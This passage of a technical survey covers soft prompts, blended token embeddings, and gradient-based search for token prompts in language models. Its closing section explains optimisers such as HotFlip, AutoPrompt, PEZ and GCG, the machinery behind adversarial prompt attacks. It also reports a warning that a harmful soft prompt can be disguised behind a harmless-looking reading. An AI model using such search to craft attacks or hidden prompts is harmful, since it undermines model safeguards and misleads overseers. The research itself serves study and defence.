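As τ approaches zero, the method turns into ordinary sampling, because all the weight goes to one token, and each token is chosen with its original probability. Wu and colleagues chose τ = 0.5, which leaves some blending. Most of the improvement over plain soft tokens only brings the models back to the level of ordinary sampling. The gain beyond that is 0.4 to 1.1 points, after a search over seven values of τ.

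### Feedback that magnifies or erases a difference

A model that carried blends perfectly through its layers would still have trouble keeping their proportions once it fed its output back in as input. Backour shows this with a simple case in which two tokens, A and B, compete at every step.

Let w be the share of A in the current blend. Let Δ(A) be the log-odds of A over B as the next token after pure A, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, and let Δ(B) be the same quantity after pure B. A perfectly linear network averages the logits, so after the blend the log-odds are

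wΔ(A) + (1 − w)Δ(B)

It helps to replace w with the imbalance u = 2w − 1, which is 1 for pure A, −1 for pure B and 0 for an even blend. With L = (Δ(A) − Δ(B))/2 and b = (Δ(A) + Δ(B))/2, the log-odds become b + Lu. The softmax then turns log-odds of ℓ into a share of 1/(1 + exp(−ℓ)) for A, and converting this share back into an imbalance gives

u′ = tanh((b + Lu)/2)

Here L measures how much the predictions for what comes next differ between A and B, and b measures how far both predictions tilt in the same direction. When b is zero, the rule is u′ = tanh(Lu/2). For small values tanh(x) is close to x, so each step multiplies a small imbalance by about L/2. A small imbalance therefore grows if L is above 2 and fades if L is below 2.

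| Step | Blend when L = 4 | Blend when L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60/40 | 60/40 |
| 1 | 69/31 | 55/45 |
| 2 | 82/18 | 52/48 |
| 3 | 93/7 | 51/49 |
| 4 | 97/3 | 51/49 |

The blend loses the information in its starting proportions whether L is 4 or 1. With L = 4, it settles at about 98/2. With L = 1, it approaches an even split, and so does a blend that starts at 40/60. After a few steps, it is almost impossible to tell which token was ahead.

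The threshold isn't high. If b is zero, each token gives its own continuation 88% of the pair's combined probability at L = 2, and 98% at L = 4.

In real text, the competing tokens change at every step. Backour therefore let Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it continue from each of two words separately for 50 steps, and blended only the logits of the two continuations. L was mostly above 2 in both models, and b was much smaller. Blends that started just above and just below one half soon ended up on opposite sides of it. Since no blend passed through the layers, the softmax and the feedback must have caused this.

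Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem. The temperature divides the logits, and therefore L, so a high enough temperature makes an imbalance fade instead of grow. Even at L = 2, an imbalance shrinks slowly, because tanh(u) is smaller than u. Zhang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which would raise L by two-thirds and make a switch more likely.

Backour also varied the temperature and found that the behaviour changed at about L = 2. However, this test applied the formula to L values that had already been measured, so it checks the algebra more than the models. A correction that works in every context would have to depend on the context, and Backour proves that, for a blend of K tokens, such a correction may need at least K − 1 separate pieces of information about the context.

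### Blends in diffusion models

Diffusion language models use blends differently. They start with a row of mask tokens and fill in several positions at a time. Filling two positions independently can produce a nonsensical combination, such as "Harry Wars" when the answer should be either "Harry Potter" or "Star Wars".

*Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* tries to prevent this without retraining the model. Its method fills each open position with a soft token, made by blending the mask token's embedding with a weighted average of the most likely candidates' embeddings. In LLaDA-8B, the mask embedding and this average are about 89 degrees apart, so linear blends of the two are too short.

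The study uses spherical interpolation instead. If m and c are the directions of the mask embedding and the candidate average, θ is the angle between them, and λ is the share of the way to go, the soft token is

r · [sin((1 − λ)θ) · m + sin(λθ) · c] / sin θ

where r is the length of the mask embedding. For θ = 90 degrees and λ = 0.3, the weights are 0.89 and 0.45. Their squares add up to one, so the length doesn't change.

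This improved accuracy in most of the settings tested, across four models and four benchmarks. The largest gains were on HumanEval, a set of coding problems. When the model Dream filled in four tokens per step, it solved 17.7% of the problems with plain masks, 23.8% with linear blends and 32.3% with spherical ones. LLaDA-2.0 mini's gains on school mathematics were more typical, with scores of 83.1%, 85.8% and 87.4% for the same three methods.

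Spherical interpolation also beat linear blends stretched to the same length, winning all six comparisons by 0.6 to 6.1 points, so lost length doesn't fully explain its advantage. Stretched linear blends lie on the same arc as spherical ones and differ only in how far along it a given λ places them. A linear method that adjusted λ at each position could produce the same vectors, so the benefit seems to come from moving the right distance along the arc, not from the shape of the path.

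Nigam, Bansal and colleagues (2026) support the spherical method with a different experiment in *Lost in Interpolation*. They continued training a small diffusion model of 169 million parameters with each kind of blend. The angle between the mask embedding and the average prediction stayed near 73 degrees. Spherical blends scored 28% to 56% higher than linear ones on a measure of similarity to human text. However, with the fewest generation steps, plain masks and linear blends scored only about 0.009 out of 1.

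Nigam and colleagues argue that a linear blend fails because it leaves the sphere, and that rescaling it doesn't put it on the shortest path. The claim about rescaling is mistaken, for the reason just given. Leaving the sphere is a doubtful explanation in their own model, which learned to give the predictions an average share of only 3% in linear blends. If the endpoints are equally long and 73 degrees apart, such a blend is only about 2% too short. The spherical version also averaged the candidates differently, which may have contributed to the gain.

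#### Agreement between candidates

*Rethinking Soft Tokens* also tested what these models do with a blend, using 70 prompts with two to four masked positions and two acceptable answers each, like the one about Harry Potter. For every combination of candidates and masks that the soft tokens could stand for, it computed the model's ordinary prediction. It then combined these predictions in two ways, additively as a weighted average and multiplicatively as a weighted geometric mean.

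The predictions from soft tokens were closer to the multiplicative mixture in all four models. In LLaDA, the divergence was 0.04 from the multiplicative mixture and 0.21 from the additive one, where 0 means identical and 0.69 is the maximum. A network that processed blends linearly through its layers would also produce the multiplicative mixture, which is a geometric mean. So on these short prompts, diffusion models may preserve blends better than the models that Wu and colleagues tested, possibly because the mask token has 70% of the weight here and the models have learned to treat a mask as an unknown token.

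The models probably use the candidates rather than responding only to the mask, although the divergences alone don't establish this. The study also compared the models' predictions for whole answers with those they make when filling in one token at a time, which avoids mismatched pairs. With soft tokens, LLaDA's divergence from the one-at-a-time predictions fell from 2.20 to 0.25, so the candidates clearly had an effect.

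A geometric mean gives a low probability to any word that a heavily weighted candidate makes very unlikely. If "Star" is a candidate for the first position, "Potter" becomes less likely in the second, and the feedback pushes both positions towards words that fit together. Here the blend helps the model settle on one answer, whereas Soft Thinking was meant to keep several possibilities open.

### What changes when models train on blends

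Training a model on blends might teach it to use them. In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025), Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters in three ways: with ordinary tokens, with blends ("soft" tokens) plus random noise, and with "fuzzy" tokens, which are almost pure tokens plus the same noise. The noise lets the model try different lines of reasoning, as sampling does in ordinary training.

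On a single attempt, the three methods were about equally accurate. With 32 attempts per problem, models trained on soft or fuzzy tokens usually solved more problems at least once. Before training on school mathematics, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model solved 82.0% of a set of competition problems at least once in 32 attempts. Training with ordinary tokens lowered this to 72.4%, while training with fuzzy tokens raised it to 83.2% and with soft tokens to 84.8%. Most of the difference arises because ordinary training made the model's answers less varied, which the other two methods avoided.

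Training with blends was useful, but the blending itself probably contributed little, since fuzzy tokens worked nearly as well. Butt and colleagues generally got the best results by testing with ordinary tokens, regardless of how they had trained the model. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they also found no benefit from soft tokens in normally trained models.

*Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (Jain and Rappazzo, 2025) reports larger benefits from a related method. The model samples several tokens at each reasoning step, and the program combines their embeddings into one input. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, this improved results on seven of ten types of reasoning puzzle by 5% to 35%, and it matched ordinary training with half as many attempts per question. The hidden states also had higher entropy, which would fit a wider search but doesn't show that a single blend maintains two lines of reasoning.

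*Multiplex Thinking* (2026) makes a more theoretical case for the same kind of blend. If a model draws K tokens independently, the entropy of the draws is K times that of one draw, which gives reinforcement learning more possibilities to explore. This figure overstates the variety of the blends, because averaging discards the order of the draws. Two draws from a pair of equally likely tokens have an entropy of 2 bits, but they yield only three different averages, with an entropy of 1.5 bits.

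#### Compressing a text into averages

Blends can also stand for several tokens in a row. In *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models*, Yerram, He and Choi (2026) cut written reasoning into spans of two to four tokens and replaced each span with the plain average of its token embeddings. They trained models to predict the tokens in the next span, then use the average of those tokens' embeddings as the next input.

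These blends weight their tokens equally, like the ones that made QwQ fail, but a trained model can use them. On simple arithmetic word problems, Llama-3.2-1B got 62.1% right with spans of two tokens, compared with 65.0% when it reasoned in ordinary tokens. However, the model has to recover all the tokens in a span rather than keep alternative continuations apart.

The method worked well only for short reasoning. On harder problems, where the natural reasoning texts were about 350 tokens long, the best continuous method Yerram and colleagues tested reached only about 40% of the accuracy of ordinary reasoning. Averaging loses word order, so the three-token spans "8 − 5" and "5 − 8" give the same vector. This may matter more in long texts, although Yerram and colleagues attribute part of the drop in accuracy to errors that build up from step to step.

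#### Models that learn to reason without words

Another approach, Coconut, skips the vocabulary and feeds the model's last hidden state back as its next input. This input, called a latent thought, doesn't have to be a blend of token embeddings. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested Coconut on puzzles that require following a chain of made-up facts, such as "every dax is a wug", with several possible paths at each step.

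Latent thoughts barely improved the accuracy of pretrained models fine-tuned to use this method. GPT-2 answered 99.0% of the puzzles correctly with or without them, and three other models lost at most one percentage point without latent thoughts. The models already ranked the final answer highest at the first reasoning step, so they solved the puzzles without working through the steps.

In the study, only the small models trained from scratch on latent thoughts showed signs of holding several alternatives at once. A two-layer model scored 94.5% with its latent thoughts and 13.8% without them. Halfway through a puzzle, the correct next point had the highest probability, but the wrong neighbours kept a substantial share.

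The drop in accuracy shows that the model relied on its latent thoughts, but the evidence that those thoughts represented alternatives comes from the probabilities. The models were also tiny, had a vocabulary of 40 tokens, and were tested on a puzzle suited to parallel search. Width mattered more than depth. With about 15 million parameters each, a wide two-layer model reached 96.0% accuracy, while a narrow twelve-layer model reached 72.4% and did almost as well without latent thoughts as with them.

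Ordinary language training doesn't always prevent a model from holding alternatives in its latent thoughts. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues first taught some of the small models to solve the puzzles in written steps, and these models still held alternatives after switching to latent thoughts. It is unclear whether a large pretrained model could learn this too, or whether its existing shortcuts would always be easier to use.

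## Soft prompts: useful vectors that match no words

Soft prompts are input vectors that gradient descent chooses based only on how well the model performs a task, unlike midpoints, which the experimenter picks in advance. Soft prompts can control a model precisely while lying far from every token embedding, which makes them the best evidence that a model can use vectors that match no token.

### How prompt tuning works

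The standard method comes from Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. It has five steps:

1. Freeze the model's weights so that training cannot change them.
2. Create k new vectors, each with as many entries as a token embedding.
3. Put them in front of the embeddings of an input text and run the model on the whole sequence.
4. Compute the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability.
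5. Adjust the entries of the k vectors slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeat with new examples.

If P is the set of k vectors, E(x) the embeddings of the input x, and y the correct answer, the loss is

loss(P) = average over the examples of −log p(y | P, E(x))

Lester and colleagues applied this to T5, a family of Google models. For the largest, with 11 billion parameters, five vectors contain only 20,480 adjustable numbers. With 100 vectors, that model did as well on a set of eight language tasks as a copy with all its weights trained. It also gave strong results with a single vector.

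The vectors need starting values. Lester and colleagues tried random numbers, the embeddings of common tokens, and the embeddings of the task's possible answers. When an answer consisted of several tokens, they averaged its token embeddings, so some soft prompts began as blends. The choice of starting values made a large difference in small models and almost none in the largest.

After training, Lester and colleagues looked up the five tokens nearest to each vector by angle. These often formed tight groups, such as "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%", although the prompt as a whole made little sense. They took the groups as a sign that the vectors were "word-like". But tokens with related meanings have similar embeddings, so a vector that points even slightly towards "completely" also points towards its synonyms, and its nearest tokens can form a tight group even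 when it isn't close to any of them.

### Any text will do

Replacing each vector with its nearest token turns a soft prompt into text. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, asked whether that text needs to have anything to do with the prompt's task. They chose an unrelated target text and added a penalty for straying from it:

loss(P) + γ · (1/k) · Σ |P(i) − e(i)|²

Here P(i) is the i-th vector of the prompt and e(i) is the embedding of the i-th token in the target text. The search started from the target text's embeddings and, with γ at 0.01, balanced doing the task against staying near the text.

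The researchers used GPT-2 Large and five classification tasks. Their 62 target texts were 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences, and they ran each search three times. The table gives the averages in per cent. Overlap measures how many words the nearest tokens share with the target text.

| Task | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy with the penalty | Overlap with the target text |
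|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two ratings | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, five ratings | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| News topics | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

An overlap of 94% usually means that one word is wrong. One prompt sorted news articles with 89.2% accuracy while its nearest tokens exactly spelled out an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Prompts tied to a true description of their task lost about 1.5% of their accuracy on average, as did prompts tied to irrelevant texts.

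Soft prompts for the same task can therefore have dozens of unrelated readings, none of which is evidence of what the prompts do. Khashabi and colleagues warn that a developer could disguise a harmful prompt with a harmless reading.

This is possible because each token is the nearest one to every vector in a region around it, and the model's behaviour can vary a great deal within that region. GPT-2's activation plateaus need not conflict with this variation, because the tests that found them turned hidden states in random directions, whereas gradient descent searches for the directions that affect the output most. Gradient descent can also combine small changes at many positions, which would explain why the method struggled with texts of only four tokens, where the overlap fell below 60%.

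Someone who searches for misleading readings can find them, but an ordinary soft prompt's nearest tokens could still be informative. To check, researchers can replace the soft prompt with those tokens and measure performance again. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) did this with a model that handles images and text, and the tokens kept most of the benefit. For language models, *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) argues that this replacement should cause a fairly large loss in performance, called the discretisation gap.

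### Where the vectors land

Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues reported in *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature* (2023) that soft prompts lie in different regions of embedding space from natural language. They concluded that comparing soft prompts with text may be misleading.

In *Are All Models Multimodal?*, Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues (2026) measured this separation in detail for a related kind of vector. They trained a single linear layer to turn the output of a speech-recognition model into input vectors for a frozen language model, one for each short slice of audio. Unlike a soft prompt, these vectors change with the recording, but gradient descent again determines where they lie. Using these vectors, Gemma-3-4B got 2.98% of the words wrong on a standard set of clear recordings, compared with 4.05% for the speech model's own text generator.

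The median cosine similarity between a speech vector and its nearest token was only 0.11 to 0.14, depending on the models, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 between a token and its nearest other token. Kielian and colleagues compared 12,000 speech vectors with 163,983 tokens in Gemma 2. Only two speech vectors had any token among their ten nearest neighbours, and no token had a speech vector among its ten nearest.

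In Gemma 2, the speech vectors' median cosine with their nearest token was 0.12 to 0.135, only slightly higher than a random direction would get. In the model's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction's cosine with any one token would typically be about 0.02 in size, and the largest of 163,983 such cosines would be about 0.09. (This treats the tokens as if they pointed in random directions, which is only roughly true.) The speech vectors' nearest tokens are therefore close to arbitrary.

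Lying near tokens doesn't make a vector readable either. Kielian and colleagues fitted linear maps to the tokens that two language models share, then used the maps to try to pass speech vectors from the first model to the second. Some maps placed the vectors as close to the second model's tokens as real tokens are to one another. The transcripts were still useless, with at least half as many errors as words in every recording.

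Soft prompts that start from words often keep those words as their nearest tokens. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained prompts of 256 vectors to make a model imitate a version of itself that reinforcement learning had improved. After training, 84% to 100% of the vectors in six models were still nearest to their starting token, but in five of the six, the median cosine with that token had fallen to between 0.25 and 0.34.

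These two findings are consistent. At a cosine of 0.3, the starting token's direction accounts for only 9% of the vector's squared length. But 0.3 is still far above the cosine of about 0.09 that some unrelated token would reach by chance, so the starting token stays the nearest even when nearly all of what the vector has learned lies in other directions. The same effect could explain why Lester and colleagues often found the task's answers among the nearest tokens of vectors that had started at those answers.

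One of these prompts made a model question and check its intermediate results in mathematics. The prompt closed 86.8% of the gap between the model's predictions and those of the improved version, while written instructions to check the work closed at most 2.1%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a soft prompt "does not learn a message that can be put into words". The test doesn't establish this, since other wordings might have worked better.

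### Solutions near unrelated words

The starting point of the search for a useful vector may not matter much. Sedov, Kadamba and Hachalli Karanam (2024), in *Exploring Embedding Priors in Prompt-Tuning for Improved Interpretability and Control*, trained 20 vectors for Llama 3.2 1B from several kinds of random starting point. Some starting points were chosen to match the spread of the token embeddings, and others to avoid the region where tokens are densest. All led to about the same final quality, although training took longer from distant ones. Many trained vectors stayed near where they had started, including some far from any token.

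In one experiment, Sedov and colleagues trained vectors inserted at the last three layers, with starting values linearly interpolated between typical hidden states for arithmetic and those for web text. These vectors worked as well as the others. The researchers call this weak evidence that a model can find useful states between two domains. It is weak because training could change the vectors and every other kind of starting point also succeeded.

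In *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with images. They trained 4,800 embeddings for 40 visual concepts, using three models that generate, detect or classify images from text. Each embedding started at a word, and some that worked ended up close to words unrelated to the concept. For example, an embedding whose nearest word was "cat" made Stable Diffusion draw a vase. Embeddings near unrelated words worked about as well as those near related ones.

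Trabucco and colleagues call this "fracturing" of the embedding space, which suggests many separate regions. But one large connected region could also pass close to all ten words. Telling the two apart requires testing the points between solutions. The earlier experiment did this for learned vectors that made a model produce a fixed text, and the solutions formed a single, nearly convex set.

Trabucco and colleagues also tried to transfer the learned embeddings between two models, using a linear map fitted to more than 40,000 words that the models share. The concepts did not carry over, and the learned embeddings were specific to the model and to the word they started from.

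Kielian and colleagues' results suggest why. Such maps can move ordinary tokens between language models with little loss of performance. Replacing Gemma's shared input embeddings with ones mapped from another model lowered its score on a test of everyday physical reasoning only from 78.7% to 77.5%. But speech vectors vary along directions that tokens hardly use, so a map fitted to tokens contains little information about those directions. A map fitted to the speech vectors themselves worked well. The correspondence between two models' words therefore doesn't determine how the rest of their input spaces correspond.

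### Asking the model to describe the prompt

A vector far from every word's embedding can still have an effect that words can describe. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) trained soft prompts from random values to imitate ordinary text prompts, and with enough sample documents, their effects converged on those of the originals. Newer methods therefore interpret a soft prompt by having the model generate a description of it instead of looking up the nearest tokens.

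In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025) use a method called InSPEcT to get a model to describe a soft prompt in words. They run the model on the soft prompt and save its hidden states at one layer. Then they give the model a list of short task descriptions that ends in a row of x's, replace the hidden states of the x's with the saved ones, and let the model continue the list. For a soft prompt trained on film reviews, Llama 2 wrote "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative".

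To validate the method, the researchers counted how many of the task's answer labels appeared in each description and compared its words with those in 8 to 10 reference descriptions. The best descriptions contained every label and scored 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1 for word overlap. The descriptions improved as the prompts became more accurate.

Part of this success may come from the prompts' direct effect on the output, because a prompt that makes a model answer "positive" or "negative" might bring out those words whatever the model is doing. The researchers' other test is less open to this objection. They trained prompts on a dataset in which certain words are misleading cues to the answer, and asked which features the prompts used. The model's predictions were usually biased in the expected direction when a description mentioned such words, and the bias averaged about zero when it did not. This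 is still a correlation, and Ramati and colleagues did not edit a description to see whether the behaviour changed with it.

*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) shows that a soft prompt can affect how the model describes it. The paper trained four vectors to make Gemma 3 4B answer as if it had been told to respond in Spanish. When asked what the vectors meant, the model replied in Spanish but did not say that the instruction was to use Spanish.

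Training the vectors inside sentence frames such as "Be ___." and "You should ___.", instead of placing them before the user's message, fixed this. When asked about the new vectors, the model answered "Please respond in Spanish." For a prompt that imitated "Be concise.", it gave that exact phrase, whereas the version without frames had produced answers such as "Rewrite." Both versions reproduced almost all of the original instruction's effect, closing 99% of the gap in predictions with frames and 97% without.

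The tokens nearest to a soft prompt for conciseness gave no clue to its purpose. They included "London" and words in Bengali, Chinese and Korean, all with cosines of about 0.09, which is roughly the level expected by chance given Gemma 3's 2,560 dimensions and quarter of a million tokens.

Since the original instructions were known, the study could check the descriptions against them. It also used a sparse autoencoder to compare the concepts active inside the model. The instruction to be concise activated 532 concepts. The framed prompt also activated 36 of these (7%), and the unframed one only 5. The framed prompt and the instruction therefore had nearly the same effect on the output, but through largely different internal states.

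A harder target was a literary style that the researchers produced by changing the model's hidden states, so it had no original wording. The framed prompt closed 66% of the gap, compared with 76% without frames. The descriptions ranged from "Emulate J.G. Ballard." to characters that the model had invented. These results are promising but preliminary, since the study covered three targets and one small model.

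### What soft prompts cannot do

A vector that isn't restricted to token embeddings can prompt a model to produce more different outputs than a single token can. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) proved in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that, in a specially built model, choosing one input vector is enough to produce any text of N tokens. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^N such texts, while choosing a single token gives at most V. The advantage also appears in LLaMA-7B, a real model. Using each of its 32,000 tokens as a prompt gave 24,426 different completions, but a partial search over single vectors found 46,812 different ten-token sequences.

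A soft prompt cannot rewrite the model's own calculations, however. Attention is the part of a layer that gathers information from other positions, and it gives each position a share of a fixed total. If the soft prompt takes a share a, then every other share A becomes

A′ = (1 − a) · A

Suppose three words receive 60%, 30% and 10% of the attention. If the soft prompt takes half the attention, their shares fall to 30%, 15% and 5%, in the same ratio as before. The prompt also adds its own contribution to the result, but for a single vector this always points in the same direction, whatever the text. The derivation assumes that the text's vectors reach the layer unchanged, which is guaranteed only at the first layer.

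Petrov and colleagues illustrated the limit with a small model trained to sort numbers in ascending order. Retraining its weights taught it to sort in descending order, but learned prefixes did not, even though they are more powerful than soft prompts because they supply new vectors at every layer. They conclude that prefixes and soft prompts can bring out and combine skills a model already has, but may not teach it a task that needs new attention patterns. Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with this conclusion. Their prompts recovered at least 90% of the improvement from reinforcement learning in 22 of 23 settings, perhaps because that training had mostly strengthened existing skills.

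### Why a learned vector is not a midpoint

It would be tempting to conclude that models understand the space between tokens after all. But many learned vectors are not between tokens in the sense of being blends. As in the earlier argument about the hull of random points, a blend v must have a dot product of at least |v|² with one of its endpoints. If all the embeddings have length r, dividing by |v| gives

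|v| ≤ r · cos(v, t)

where t is the token nearest to v by angle. A blend that makes a wide angle with every token must therefore be short. The highest cosine between any of the 12,000 speech vectors and a token in Gemma 2 was 0.189, so a blend in such a position could be at most about a fifth as long as a token. The speech vectors in the Gemma models are typically slightly longer than the average token. Unless some token is more than five times the average length, they lie outside the convex hull. By contrast, the midpoint of two perpendicular embeddings has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them.

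A successful soft prompt shows that at least one useful set of vectors exists, but finding it took a search that may have adjusted many thousands of numbers. The midpoint between two token embeddings is not chosen for its usefulness, so it can be meaningless even in a model where a soft prompt works very well.

A vector can also be useful without having had a meaning beforehand. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) reports that vectors from outside the token set can be very effective prompts even for untrained networks, which have not learned what any input means. Gradient descent finds inputs that the network happens to map to the right outputs.

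Gradient descent makes steady progress on soft prompts from many starting points, which it could hardly do if the loss were erratic everywhere. This counts against the common expectation, suggested in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, that the space between embeddings may be "highly jagged and unruly" because the model never sees it in training. But gradient descent only needs a smooth enough path to one good solution, and that path need not pass between any two particular words. To test a blend of "radio" and "laundry" in the same way, we would have to confine the search to the segment between them, where the proportion is the only number left to adjust.

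## From optimised vectors back to tokens: prompt search and attacks

A soft prompt is useful only to someone who can put arbitrary vectors into a model. Everyone else needs a prompt made of tokens, and there are too many possible prompts to try them all. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens.

### Relaxing and rounding

A prompt search starts from a loss, L, which measures how far the model's output is from what the searcher wants. The task is to

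minimise L(E[x₁], …, E[xₙ]) over all token sequences x₁, …, xₙ

Gradient descent works by making small changes, and a token can't change slightly. Searchers therefore often "relax" the problem by allowing blends:

1. Give every token in the vocabulary a score at each position, and turn the scores into weights with a softmax.
2. Feed the model the blend of token embeddings with those weights.
3. Adjust the scores by gradient descent until the loss stops falling.
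4. Round each blend to the token with the most weight.

A looser version adjusts the input vectors freely, as in prompt tuning, and rounds each one to its nearest token.

A single token is also a blend, with all the weight on that token. The best blends are therefore at least as good as the best token sequence, and usually better. Rounding them to tokens loses some or all of this advantage, and this loss is called the discretisation gap.

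### A good midpoint between two bad tokens

Suppose a prompt has one position and two candidate tokens, a and b. The loss is 1.0 at a, 1.2 at b and 0.1 at their midpoint. The simplest curve through these three points is

f(λ) = 1 − 3.8λ + 4λ²

where λ is the share of b. Gradient descent finds the lowest point at λ = 0.475, where the loss is just under 0.1. Rounding then gives a, with a loss of 1.0. If a third token had a loss of 0.5 but no weight in the best blend, rounding would miss it.

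This loss is convex, so its lowest point is easy to find, but that point need not be at a token. If the loss were linear, no blend could have a lower loss than the best of its tokens, because the loss at a blend would be the weighted average of the losses at those tokens. A network's loss isn't linear, because normalisation, attention and the softmax are nonlinear.

The searcher can relax the problem without creating a gap by treating the weights as probabilities, drawing a token for each position, and minimising the average loss over many draws. That average can't fall below the loss of the best sequence. However, calculating it exactly would take a separate model run for every possible sequence, and a small sample gives a noisy estimate. Feeding in the blend takes only one run, but it gives the loss of the blend rather than the average loss of the sequences.

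### Estimating the effect of a swap

A search can also avoid blends altogether by holding real tokens and swapping one at a time. Trying every swap at one position in GPT-2 would take about 50,000 runs. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, estimated the effects of all swaps from a single gradient. If a position holds the embedding a, and g is the gradient of the loss there, then the loss after swapping in b is

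f(b) ≈ f(a) + g·(b − a)

One forward and one backward pass give g, and each candidate then needs only a dot product.

The estimate is accurate for small steps, but swaps are not small, and the formula assumes that the slope at a stays the same all the way to b. In the example above, the slope at a is −3.8, so the estimated loss at b is −2.8, while the true loss is 1.2. Starting from b, the slope is 4.2, so the estimated loss at a is −3.0, while the true loss is 1.0. The estimate predicts a large drop in loss for both swaps, but replacing a with b raises the loss by 0.2, and replacing b with a lowers it by only 0.2.

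An activation plateau leads to the opposite error. Suppose the loss is

f(λ) = 1 / (1 + exp(20(λ − ½)))

which falls from almost 1 to almost 0, mostly near the halfway point. The slope at a is only about −0.0009, so the estimate predicts almost no benefit from a swap that would solve the problem.

These errors matter less if they affect all candidates equally, because a search only needs to rank them. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) tested the ranking in searches for texts that strongly activate concepts identified in Gemma 2 2B by a sparse autoencoder. For 50 concepts, it replayed earlier searches, sampled replacement tokens from the 1,024 with the best estimates, and recorded which replacements helped.

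Helpful swaps were almost equally common at every rank within the 1,024, although the top ranks produced a disproportionate share of the total gain. When the researchers sampled from the whole vocabulary instead, tokens with better estimates helped more often. So the estimate is useful for narrowing the vocabulary but poor at choosing among the tokens that remain. Many of the helpful tokens it ranked lowest were punctuation or formatting.

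*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the estimate in this limited way. The program shortlists 10 to 100 tokens, runs the model with each one, and keeps the best. With the prompts it found, RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, classified 91.4% of film reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a prompt the researchers wrote. The best prompt added the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" after the review.

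### Pulling the search towards tokens

Another remedy keeps the blends but penalises mixing. In the example with two tokens, we can add γλ(1 − λ) to the loss, which is zero at both tokens and highest at the midpoint. The result depends on γ:

- If γ is 2, the lowest point is still a blend, with 45% b.
- If γ is 4, the total is 1 + 0.2λ, a straight line whose lowest point is at a, the better token.
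- If γ is 6, the total has a peak at 55% b, so a search that starts with more than 55% b ends at b, the worse token.

A weak penalty leaves the gap in place, while a strong one traps the search at a nearby token. The right strength depends on how curved the loss is, which the searcher doesn't know in advance. A low softmax temperature also pushes the weights towards a single token.

*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Goldblum and colleagues, 2023) introduced PEZ, which stores freely adjustable vectors but rounds them to their nearest tokens before each run of the model. It computes the gradient at those tokens and uses it to move the stored vectors. Small moves accumulate until a stored vector becomes closer to a different token. If PEZ overwrote the stored vectors with the rounded ones, it would undo every move too small to change which token is nearest.

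PEZ never evaluates the misleading midpoint in the example. But the slope at a pushes the stored vector towards b, and the slope at b pushes it back, so the search alternates between the two tokens and the program has to record which one was better.

### How large is the gap?

Wen and colleagues compared token prompts with soft prompts for GPT-2 Large. Akar (2026) made a similar comparison in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, with the goal of getting a model to answer English questions in German. Akar first computed a direction that shifts the model's hidden states towards German answers, then searched for 20 tokens or 20 free vectors that would produce the same shift when placed after a question.

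| Task | Model | No learned prompt | Tokens | Free vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, accuracy | GPT-2 Large | 80.84% | 88.05% | 93.35% |
| News topics with four training examples each, accuracy | GPT-2 Large | 58.34% | 74.15% | 79.93% |
| Answers in German | Gemma-2-2B | – | 53.33% | 96.67% |
| Answers in German | Qwen3-1.7B | – | 80.00% | 93.33% |

In the two classification tasks, searches designed for tokens achieved 58% and 73% of the improvement that free vectors did. When Akar just rounded the optimised vectors to their nearest tokens, the model gave no German answers.

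The German results are less precise than they look, because each percentage comes from only 30 questions. Running Gemma at higher numerical precision raised its result for tokens from 53.33% to 70.00%, which Akar considers within the normal variation between runs.

Free vectors don't always outperform tokens, either. When Akar doubled the strength of the shift, Qwen answered in German 96.67% of the time with tokens but only 70.00% with free vectors, because with free vectors it often gave an empty answer. The search here was matching hidden states, and when the target is excessive, a vector that matches it more closely can produce worse behaviour.

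Published gaps between token prompts and optimised vectors may arise because the best token prompt is worse than the best vectors, because the search failed to find that prompt, or both. Nobody knows the best ten-token prompt for classifying film reviews, so a better search might narrow the gap on that task.

### Recovering a known text

Prompt recovery separates the two causes. The researcher runs a model on a text, hides the text, and searches for it using only the model's output or hidden states. The original text reproduces these exactly, so it is a token sequence with a loss of zero. No vector can do better, so any failure is due to the search.

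In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories. They used 10,000 sequences of one to ten random tokens and gave each method the model's scores for a single next token.

| Method | How it searches | Texts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| SODA | Blends, with several additions | 79.5% |
| Embedding search | Free vectors | 24.6% |
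| PEZ | Free vectors, rounded at every step | 14.1% |
| GCG | Token swaps shortlisted by gradient | 11.8% |

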